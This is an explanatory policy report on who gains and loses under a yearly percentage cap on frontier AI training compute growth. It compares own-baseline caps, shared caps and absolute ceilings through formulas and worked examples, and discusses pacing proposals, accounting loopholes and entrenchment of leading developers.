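# Who gains and who loses under a yearly percentage cap on frontier AI compute growth

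## Training compute, the frontier and the idea of a yearly growth cap

A growth cap on AI compute would limit how much the computing power used to train the most advanced AI models could increase each year, using a set percentage. Its supporters want AI to improve slowly enough for safety research, testing and lawmaking to keep up. The idea dates from 2023, but no government had adopted such a cap by early December 2026. During 2026, leaders of the top AI companies backed the broader aim of deliberately slowing frontier AI, and draft legislation in the US Congress took it up.

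Who gains and who loses under a yearly cap depends not only on the percentage but also on whether it applies to each company's own compute or sets one limit for all. If each company may add 58% to its own training run, a company with an enormous run gains far more compute than one with a small run, and a company that has never trained a large model has nothing to take 58% of. If there is one limit for all, companies that are behind can grow as fast as their money allows until they reach it.

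### Training compute

Training is the process that adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

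Developers seldom publish how much compute a training run used, but outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second. A hundred thousand of them at 40% of full speed would need about 145 days to perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A second method multiplies the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens, this gives nearly the same total.

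Because these quantities grow by multiplication, people in the field count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, which is an increase of about 58%. OOMs are convenient because they can be added, so five years at 0.2 OOMs a year make one OOM, a tenfold increase.

Slowing AI by capping training compute relies on the link between compute and performance. Extra compute allows a larger model, more data, or more practice by trial and error. Since 2020 researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, and that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by a roughly similar proportion. In *Trends in AI* (2026), the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI attributes most of the progress in AI to scale.

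AI capability depends on methods as well as training compute. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. The top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single trend to training compute for the whole period since 2020, so better methods can evidently speed up progress without a matching jump in the size of training runs. A cap on compute would not restrict those methods. If it covered only the training of individual models, it would also leave most of developers' chip use unrestricted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers compute for research and inference (running finished models for users) as well as training.

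### How fast the largest runs are growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The figure of "four to five times", which still appears in articles, is an older estimate.

Grok 4's training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the record in late 2026 is probably well above that. If the fivefold trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now be near 5×10²⁷ FLOP, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

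Training compute grows because companies use more chips at once, train for longer, and buy better chips. Not all of this can continue. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, but there are economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, a length frontier runs should reach around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once that share is large, their growth will depend much more on how fast the world makes chips, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year, half the pace of training compute.

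Frontier growth may therefore slow without any rule, which matters for the choice of percentage. If the leaders' uncapped growth fell to 2.5 times a year (a rise of 150%), a cap of 58% a year would still hold them back, but a cap of 200% might have no effect.

### Four kinds of developer

"Frontier" can mean the largest training run or the most capable model, and different companies may have each. For a compute cap, a leader is a developer whose largest run is at or near the frontier. The sizes of recent runs are mostly secret, so capability has to serve as a stand-in, and by that measure Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest leaders. Their models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the capabilities index, according to the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending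 is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

A fast follower is behind the frontier but has the money and chips to grow faster than a cap would let the leaders grow. Meta fits this description. Its models trail those of the two leaders, but its Hyperion data centre should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is harder to classify because it has done the largest known training run but doesn't have the most capable model. A rule that counts FLOP would probably treat it as a leader.

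New entrants have little or no past training compute. Among well-known companies, the closest example is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It publishes so little that outsiders can hardly tell how much training it has done.

The last kind, the open-weight developer, is defined by publishing its finished models for anyone to download and modify, so it overlaps with the others. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is one example. Chinese developers are already tightly limited by a shortage of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

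### The 0.2 OOMs target

The best-known number for a growth cap comes from an online proposal of early 2023, the "0.2 OOMs/year target". Under it, humanity as a whole would keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested the figure. The model was the 2°C target of the Paris climate agreement: a single number, easy to remember and to check, around which governments, companies and individuals could coordinate before anyone had worked out the detailed policy. The proposal was deliberately vague about how to measure growth, but it did come with a suggested limit for each year, in FLOP per model:

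log₁₀(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The limit is thus 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032, and it is the same for every developer. OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, already exceeded the limit when it was released in March 2023. Under the limit, nobody could have trained a model of that size until 2029, or one with as much compute as Grok 4 until 2036.

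Epoch AI's current figures show how sharp a slowdown this would be.

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 0.7 | 5.2 months | about 3,000× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | about 100× |
| Training compute under the 0.2 OOMs target | 1.58× | 0.2 | 18 months | 10× |
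| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | about 7× |

The last two rows are close together, so if chips kept improving at the present rate, a developer increasing its training compute by exactly 58% a year would get nearly all the extra compute from better chips. The cost of its largest run would rise by only about 6% a year, whereas the cost of frontier training now grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

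An early objection is based on the gap between the second and third rows. If chip production outgrows the permitted training runs by 0.2 OOMs a year, then after five years the world's spare capacity relative to the limit is ten times what it was at the start. Critics call this an overhang. Anyone who broke the rule, or waited for it to lapse, could make a sudden large jump in training compute. Some critics preferred a limit slightly above the growth rate of hardware, which would close the gap slowly. Defenders of the cap replied that the compute needed for dangerous systems might not be far off, and that policing a few rule-breakers could be easier than making such systems safe in a hurry. The strength of the objection depends largely on enforcement. The overhang also affects who gains from the cap, because fast followers have spare chips.

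Another critic objected to the climate analogy because the Paris agreement sets a maximum temperature rather than allowing a fixed amount of warming each decade. The closer parallel would be an absolute ceiling on compute. A further objection was that the cap would be unfair from the start. If it began below GPT-4, every developer without a model of that size would have to accept second-class status until 2029 and would be unlikely to sign up. The proposed remedy was to start the cap at the existing frontier. There is now little alternative, because the original formula allows about 6×10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, roughly an eightieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

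### Limits on something other than compute

The 0.2 OOMs target is a yearly percentage cap on training compute growth. The more prominent proposals since then are mostly about capability or time.

OpenAI came closest in wording when *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers might agree on a yearly limit to how fast "AI capability at the frontier" grows. It also offered an alternative, a joint project set up by major governments. The limit applied to capability and had no number. The document mentioned compute separately, as a possible threshold above which an international authority would inspect and audit developers, and as something that authority could track. The difference matters in practice because FLOP can be counted and there is no agreed unit of capability. Readers of the 0.2 OOMs proposal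 tried to devise one, a basket of benchmarks similar to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. OpenAI's more recent position includes no yearly rate. The company now wants governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and it puts meeting those standards ahead of capability growth where the two conflict.

The word "pacing" caught on in the summer of 2026. On July 28, according to Willison's weblog, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It opened with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and soon had more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not propose a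 limit. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Pacing in this sense is a timetable for capability levels, which a compute cap might help to keep.

One of the signatories was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who set out a three-step plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. The first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. The third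 is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give frontier developers, including Anthropic, time for safety work while they keep their commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead.

In November Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving AI, and pacing. Anthropic's own speed limit is a waiting period, not a percentage cap on compute. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the delay could grow over time.

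The draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) is the proposal that leaves the most room for a compute cap. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced its outline on November 19, 2026, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with pacing. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, could require companies to set and keep to limits on either how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so a regulator could use this power to impose a growth cap, although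 the clause contains no percentage. Companies would specify their own bounds, which suggests a separate limit for each, but nothing in the clause would obviously stop the regulator from holding them all to the same one. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time frontier training runs would be about 11 times larger if they grew fivefold a year.

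## What the percentage is measured against

The draft SAFE AI Act's clause on development inputs allows a limit on compute to be either a yearly percentage or a fixed amount. The text that Hashim and colleagues quote gives no starting point for a percentage. For a small developer, the starting point can matter more than the percentage itself.

### The rules as formulas

Let Cᵢ(t) be the training compute of developer i's largest run in year t, where year 0 is the baseline. Let g be the yearly growth the rule permits, written as a decimal, so g is about 0.58 for a 58% cap. Let L(0) be the training compute of the largest run by any developer in year 0.

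An own-baseline cap ties each developer to its own starting point:

Cᵢ(t) ≤ Cᵢ(0) × (1 + g)^t

This is a form of grandfathering, which means giving out allowances in proportion to past activity. A developer with a baseline of zero has an allowance of zero in every later year.

A shared growth cap puts the frontier's starting point in place of the developer's own:

Cᵢ(t) ≤ L(0) × (1 + g)^t

The formula in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* is of this kind, with 2022 as year 0 and 10²⁴ FLOP as L(0). A shared cap can also follow what developers actually do. If M(t − 1) is the largest run by anyone in the previous year, the rule becomes:

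Cᵢ(t) ≤ (1 + g) × M(t − 1)

The fixed path and the version based on last year's largest run set the same limits until the leader uses less than its whole allowance in a year.

An absolute ceiling has no growth term at all:

Cᵢ(t) ≤ K

Each formula gives a maximum. A developer trains with that maximum or with as much compute as its money and chips allow, whichever is smaller, so an own-baseline cap of 58% would not constrain a company that could manage only 30% growth a year.

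### Four developers under each rule

Suppose the leader's largest run is 100 units, a fast follower's is 25, an open-weight developer's is 10 and a new entrant's is 1. (If a unit is 5×10²⁴ FLOP, the leader's run is the size of Grok 4's.) The cap permits growth by a factor of 1.585 a year, which is 0.2 OOMs, and the ceiling is 300 units. Without a rule, each developer could grow fourfold a year, somewhat slower than the recent trend at the frontier. After three years the largest runs would be:

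| Rule | Leader | Fast follower | Open-weight developer | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| No cap | 6,400 | 1,600 | 640 | 64 |
| Own-baseline cap | 398 | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Shared growth cap | 398 | 398 | 398 | 64 |
| Absolute ceiling of 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 64 |

With no cap and equal growth, the leader still has four times the follower's compute and a hundred times the entrant's. The cap measured against each developer's own baseline keeps those ratios the same, but each developer ends up with about a sixteenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

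The shared growth cap gives the leader the same 398 units as the own-baseline cap, but more of the other developers reach 398 units too. The follower catches up with the leader after about 1.5 years, the open-weight developer after 2.5 and the entrant after 5.0. The shared cap doesn't restrict the entrant for the first three years. It reaches 64 units by then, as it would have with no rule, while the own-baseline cap would have left it with 4.

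Under the ceiling, the leader reaches 300 units after about 0.8 years and has to stop there. The follower reaches 300 units after 1.8 years, the open-weight developer after 2.5 and the entrant after 4.1. The follower takes slightly longer to catch up than under the shared cap, because the leader can still grow fourfold a year until it hits the ceiling. The entrant takes almost a year less, because the ceiling stays fixed. With these numbers, a developer catches up sooner under the ceiling than under the shared cap if the leader starts with more than about nine times its compute.

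### How long catching up takes

The catch-up times under the shared cap come from a short calculation. Let F be the follower's starting compute and a the factor by which it can grow each year. If the leader always uses its full allowance, the two are level when

F × a^t = L(0) × (1 + g)^t

Dividing both sides by F and by (1 + g)^t gives

(a / (1 + g))^t = L(0) / F

The right-hand side is the compute lead, the ratio of the leader's training compute to the follower's. Taking logarithms gives the time:

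t = ln(compute lead) / ln(a / (1 + g))

The fast follower closes the lead in ln 4 divided by ln(4 / 1.585), or 1.386 / 0.926, which is 1.5 years. The time needed grows with the logarithm of the lead, so a lead of 100 takes only 3.3 times as long to close as a lead of 4.

The follower must be able to grow faster than the cap, so a has to be larger than 1 + g. If the two are equal, the gap never closes, and if a is smaller, the gap widens. A follower only slightly faster than the cap is hardly better off, as the catch-up times under a 58% shared cap show:

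| Follower's growth per year | Lead of 4 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 4× | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.5× | 3.0 years | 5.1 years | 10.1 years |
| 2× | 6.0 years | 9.9 years | 19.8 years |
| 1.585× or less | never | never | never |

A follower whose training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, would need about twice as long as the example suggests. The assumed fourfold rate would also be hard for the entrant to sustain, because its largest training run would have to grow a thousandfold in five years. Even if chips kept improving at the present rate, the run at the end of that period would cost well over a hundred times as much as the entrant's first.

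A stricter percentage shortens the time the leader stays ahead. A follower whose compute grows fourfold a year closes a fourfold lead in two years under a shared cap of 100%, in 1.5 years under a cap of 58%, and in one year if the leader may not grow at all. Under a cap of 300%, it never catches up. A regulator who chose the percentage purely on safety grounds would still determine how long the leader keeps its lead.

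The time each developer takes to reach a ceiling is ln(K / Cᵢ(0)) / ln(a), which doesn't depend on other developers' compute. Both formulas treat growth as smooth, but developers train their largest models in separate runs that take months. In practice, a follower would catch up when its next big run finished, perhaps half a year later than the formula implies.

### Baseline years and skipped years

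A fixed baseline gives developers a reason to do a larger run in year 0. Under an own-baseline cap, if the follower does a run of 50 units in year 0 instead of 25, its limit in year 3 is 199 instead of 100, and the limit stays twice as high for as long as the rule lasts. The run doesn't have to produce a useful model, because only the number of operations counts.

The same trick is less attractive under a shared growth cap, because a leader that doubles its baseline run pays the whole cost and the higher limit applies to everybody. The leader does gain some time, since its lead over the follower rises from 4 to 8 and the follower's catch-up time rises from 1.5 years to about 2.2.

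Delay can raise the limit, just as a large run can. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* points out that the same percentage is laxer when the starting date is later, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to stall if the baseline is the day of the negotiation. The proposal therefore set its baseline at January 1, 2022, a date already past. It estimated that training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, 0.3 more than the target. At that rate, each year of delay would have doubled the limit in every later year. With today's fivefold yearly growth, a year's delay would multiply it by about 3.2.

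Developers can't inflate a past baseline by scheduling extra runs, but a past baseline is hard on those that have grown quickly since. If a company went from 5 units to 25 in the year after the baseline date, an own-baseline cap would hold it to about 8 units for that year, a third of what it actually used. Averaging over several years would dilute a single inflated run but cause similar trouble. A developer that has grown fourfold a year to reach 100 units has a three-year average of 44, so its first-year limit would be 69.

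A rule could avoid a fixed baseline by letting each developer exceed its own previous year's run by 58%:

Cᵢ(t) ≤ (1 + g) × Cᵢ(t − 1)

Because each limit is based on the developer's previous year, a year without growth lowers its later limits. A leader that starts at 100 units and uses its full allowance trains runs of 158, 251 and 398 units over the next three years. If it spends the first year on another run of 100 units, its limits for the next two are 158 and 251, and it stays a year behind its former path for as long as the rule lasts. If it trains nothing in the first year, a literal reading of the formula sets all its later limits at zero, so a workable version would have to refer to the developer's largest run so far. Even then, developers would have a reason to use the full allowance every year, whether or not they needed a bigger model. A company that held back for more safety testing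 would have lower limits from then on, even though the rule is meant to slow AI down.

When a shared cap is based on last year's largest run, a pause by the leader can lower the limit for everyone. If the leader stays at 100 units in year 1 and nobody passes it, the limit for year 2 is 158 instead of 251. The follower, which has reached 100 units by then, loses as much room to grow as the leader does.

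Under the fixed-path formulas, a developer that pauses loses no permitted growth, because the limit keeps rising regardless. But unused growth accumulates. A leader that stood still for three years could then go from 100 units to 398 in one step, which is the kind of sudden jump a growth cap is supposed to prevent. Letting unused growth carry over for one year only would be a compromise. The largest permitted jump would then be about 2.5-fold, and a developer could pause briefly for testing without losing its place.

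### Which compute counts

The example measures each developer's largest run, but even a single run's compute can be counted in different ways. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the stage in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. They leave out earlier test runs and later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data or tasks.

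*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training compute. This measure fits the research on how performance improves with scale, and regulators don't have to measure a model again each time someone fine-tunes it. Those are good reasons when the count only decides which models need a safety report, but a growth cap gives developers a strong motive to move compute into stages that aren't counted.

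Suppose the leader uses 300 units a year on experiments, data generation and later training stages, on top of its 100-unit run. Its total is 400 units, which it could raise to 1,600 in a year. If the cap covers only the largest run, that run can use 158 units, leaving 1,442 for everything else, nearly five times as much as before. A follower that starts with a quarter of the leader's compute in every category could match the leader's largest run after 1.5 years and still have only a quarter of its total compute. The catch-up times above therefore apply only to the compute that the cap covers.

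The uncounted part can be valuable because developers find better methods through experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute behind a range of such advances. Some required training large models. Others, such as better ways of dividing work among chips, needed few total operations but a great many chips at once. Even a cap on a company's total FLOP would do little to hold back advances that need many chips for a short time.

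The EU's AI Act already uses a wider count, which adds up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting all the compute that goes into developing the final system. They wrote about thresholds, but growth caps have much the same loopholes. Their main worry is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1, yet the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used for R1. If a cap had the same gap, a developer could train a large teacher model without counting its compute, then use it to train a smaller student model that fits under the cap.

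*Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the widest definition. It counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including computation by earlier AI models that produced its data. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. In principle this would include nearly everything, but a regulator would need records of data that may have passed through several companies.

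Casper and colleagues would make two exceptions. Work done solely to reduce risks to society would not count, provided the developer could justify the exemption to an auditor. The compute behind free, openly available models and data would not count either, partly because records of their origins are often poor. The second exception makes a large difference to small developers. In the example, the entrant's allowance under the own-baseline cap is 4 units after three years. If open models are exempt, it can use all 4 to improve an open model that took 40 units to train. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggests instead that a fine-tuned model's total should include the compute of its base model, which would put the entrant far over its limit before it did any training of its own.

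If open models are exempt, a developer could also restart the count by training a base model up to its limit, publishing it, and then continuing to train it as a free public resource. Casper and colleagues suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer had released within the previous six months or so. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners can't pass a half-finished model between them.

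The cap could also be adjusted for better methods. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes that if a major innovation halves the compute needed for a given score, every model that uses it should count double. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If a 58% cap fully adjusted for this, developers would have to cut the actual operations in their training runs by about 37% a year. Without any adjustment, compute adjusted for better methods could still grow fourfold a year, which would be a rather mild slowdown. The adjustment would also be hard to apply, because the regulator would have to estimate how much each company's secret methods were worth.

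Lifland and colleagues limit all of a company's compute for AI research and development, including experiments and running AI systems that do research, so nobody has to decide which compute belongs to a particular model. They set the limits as shares of the company's compute, but a growth cap could count compute the same way. Companies could then not avoid the cap by shifting compute to experiments, but someone would have to separate research from serving customers, which may run on the same chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains why that is harder than measuring the total. A cloud company can estimate how much compute a customer has used overall, and no single run can be larger than that, but the total does not show whether the chips did one large training run, many small ones or none.

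Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might also get around the cap by having an outside firm generate training data, so that the compute appears as that firm's, or by training on records of customers' use of their models, so that it appears as customer service. They propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. Limits on a company's total compute are easy to measure and agree to, but limits on its research compute are much less so.

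Under an own-baseline cap, a developer wants its compute count to be as high as possible in year 0, which sets its allowance, and as low as possible afterwards. Auditors would therefore have to look for exaggeration in year 0 and missing compute in every later year. Casper and colleagues would permit reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, backed by itemised reports that auditors can check. If the baseline year is in the past, few companies will have kept such records, so many would be estimating their own starting allowances.

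## Developers already at the frontier

Leaders give up more compute under a growth cap than anyone else. In the four-developer example, a 58% cap leaves the leader with 398 units after three years instead of 6,400, whichever baseline the rule uses. The leader may not end up worse off as a business, because customers choose between its model and rivals' models, and the cap may hold rivals back too.

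The clearest loss for a leader is the chance to pull further ahead. If, without a rule, the leader could grow fivefold a year and the follower only 2.5-fold, a compute lead of 4 would become 32 after three years. An own-baseline cap of 58% would keep the lead at 4, while under a shared growth cap with the same percentage the follower would catch up after about three years. Some leaders may also lose more than others. If training compute grew as fast as compute spending, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year, and a cap that held both companies to 58% would stop that rise.

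### How much more slowly the models would improve

Leaders also lose the sales that a better model would have brought. How much better it would have been depends on how closely capability follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The evaluation organisation METR devised this measure, and by its figures the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

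In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, which stands for the efficiency of the developer's methods:

Y = F(A × C)

Methods improve through experiments, which use their own compute, E. Following a standard economic model of research, Whitfill and colleagues let ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate of A then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E. They call that multiple λ/β, where λ is the payoff from extra experiments and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. This gives

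growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, as with orders of magnitude (OOMs), and ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over the period, so ε must have been roughly constant. If training and experimental compute grow together, time horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. With research staff added to the model, halving compute growth still slows time horizon growth by about 45%.

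For a leading developer, which compute the cap covers can matter as much as the percentage. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. In the example, compute grows fourfold a year (0.6 OOMs) without a rule and 58% a year (0.2 OOMs) with one. With these values, the model implies that the time horizon doubles every 21 months instead of every seven if the cap covers both experiments and training. If the cap covers only the largest run and experiments still grow fourfold a year, doubling takes about 11 months.

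The evidence for a constant ε is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because the models within each family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened slightly at the top. They don't treat the result as decisive because it comes from only two families.

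A slowdown in compute growth causes longer delays if returns to compute diminish. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. They forecast that AI able to do week-long tasks would arrive two years later than the old trend suggests, or seven years later if returns diminish. Delays are also longer for harder milestones. The forecast for month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80%. A leading developer counting on selling AI that works reliably for weeks without supervision therefore has more to lose from a cap than one that sells a chatbot.

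All of these figures assume there will be no software-only speed-up, in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress accelerates without more chips. That assumption, made by Whitfill and colleagues, now looks doubtful. In their main model, better methods depend only on experimental compute, and extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. Their data end in 2025. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a compute cap would slow leaders less than Whitfill and colleagues predict, and it would probably least slow the leader whose AI is best at research.

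### What leaders keep

A cap on training compute lets leading developers keep their existing customers and revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. That income helps pay for staff. Karpf mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year, and eight- or nine-figure offers from its competitors to top engineers. Reputation also helps with hiring. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

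Leaders can also use their chips for other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example under a different kind of limit, one on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. The example company reduces that research from 64% of its compute to 19% and increases the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. A growth cap that counted experiments would push leaders in the same direction, and a company with more chips for customers can serve more of them or charge less. Leaders would also save some of the money they now spend on outbuilding one another.

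The leader also keeps its unpublished methods and its internal models, which it uses before release or never releases. Such a model can write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. A growth cap does not prevent this, but other proposals would. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a rule under which developers could use only models several months old for AI research. They rate such lags as about equal to a cap on research compute, or slightly worse, and would ideally have both. A leader might well view lags less favorably, since they would take away a research advantage that a growth cap leaves alone.

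An own-baseline cap also gives the leader much more time to sign up customers before any follower can train a model on as much compute as today's best, although the leader's own product improves more slowly in the meantime. Without a rule, the fast follower in the example needs one year to grow from 25 units to the leader's present 100. Under an own-baseline cap of 58%, it needs three years, even though the leader has four times the follower's compute in both cases. Under a shared cap, the follower still reaches 100 units after a year, and it draws level with the leader six months later.

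### The entrenchment argument

The argument that a growth cap entrenches leaders has three premises: compute is the main way a rival could overtake them, the cap removes that option, and the leaders' other advantages continue. If all three hold, whoever is ahead when the rule starts will stay ahead.

People who otherwise disagree about AI accept that compute is central to developing it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a critique of the large technology companies, attributes partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies to the developers' need for compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a developer with equally good methods but a quarter of the leader's compute produces AI with a time horizon about half as long.

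However, better methods can make up for less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a wide 95% interval of about 2 to 37. At a factor of 3.5, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader if its methods were about 13 months ahead. Such a lead would be hard to build, particularly with less compute for experiments.

A rival with good ideas can also look for a partner with chips. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees these partnerships as an efficient division of labour in which large technology platforms supply money and computing infrastructure while developers concentrate on models. The AI Now Institute sees them as making developers dependent on the platforms. On either view, a small developer that has found a better method needs a lot of compute quickly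 to make the most of it, and an own-baseline cap forbids that sudden growth.

Whether rivals can overtake the leader depends on the cap's baseline. Under an own-baseline cap, no rival can narrow the gap unless the leader leaves part of its allowance unused. A shared cap lets rivals catch up with the leader but not overtake it, which still gives the leader some protection against a richer competitor. For example, without a cap, Meta could use its Hyperion data centre to train a much larger model than anyone else's. Under a shared cap, it could at most match the leader's training compute.

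The entrenchment argument also depends on what would have happened without the cap. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes an industry that is likely to become less competitive because the supply chain, the economics and the preference for ever bigger models all favour established companies. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise finds high concentration at several layers of the industry and attributes it to the structure of the technology. If leaders would have pulled further ahead without a cap, even an own-baseline cap could leave rivals closer than they would be without it, for example by holding a lead at fourfold that would have grown to 32-fold. People who think that scale naturally concentrates the industry therefore have the least reason to expect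 a cap on scale to worsen concentration. The entrenchment argument is strongest where a particular rival was about to overtake the leader.

The leaders would keep their other advantages under either kind of cap. These would add to a permanent compute lead under an own-baseline cap, but would be the only advantages left under a shared cap once rivals had caught up in compute. Some could erode as customers switch, staff leave and methods spread to competitors. Others could grow, since a limit on compute would not stop a popular model from bringing in revenue and usage data that help its developer improve it and attract more users.

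The argument therefore holds against an own-baseline cap wherever a rival would otherwise have grown faster than the leader. It mostly fails against a shared cap, because the leaders' remaining advantage is a head start in customers and methods that they would have had without any rule.

### Chips or methods

Leaders differ in where their lead comes from. Imagine two with equally capable models. One has 100 units of training compute and ordinary methods. The other has 50 units and methods that are twice as efficient. Without a rule, the first can grow fourfold a year and the second 2.5-fold, and their methods improve at the same rate, so the second stays twice as efficient. If training compute is multiplied by relative efficiency, the two stand as follows after three years:

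| Rule | Leader rich in chips | Leader rich in methods |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| No cap | 6,400 | 1,563 |
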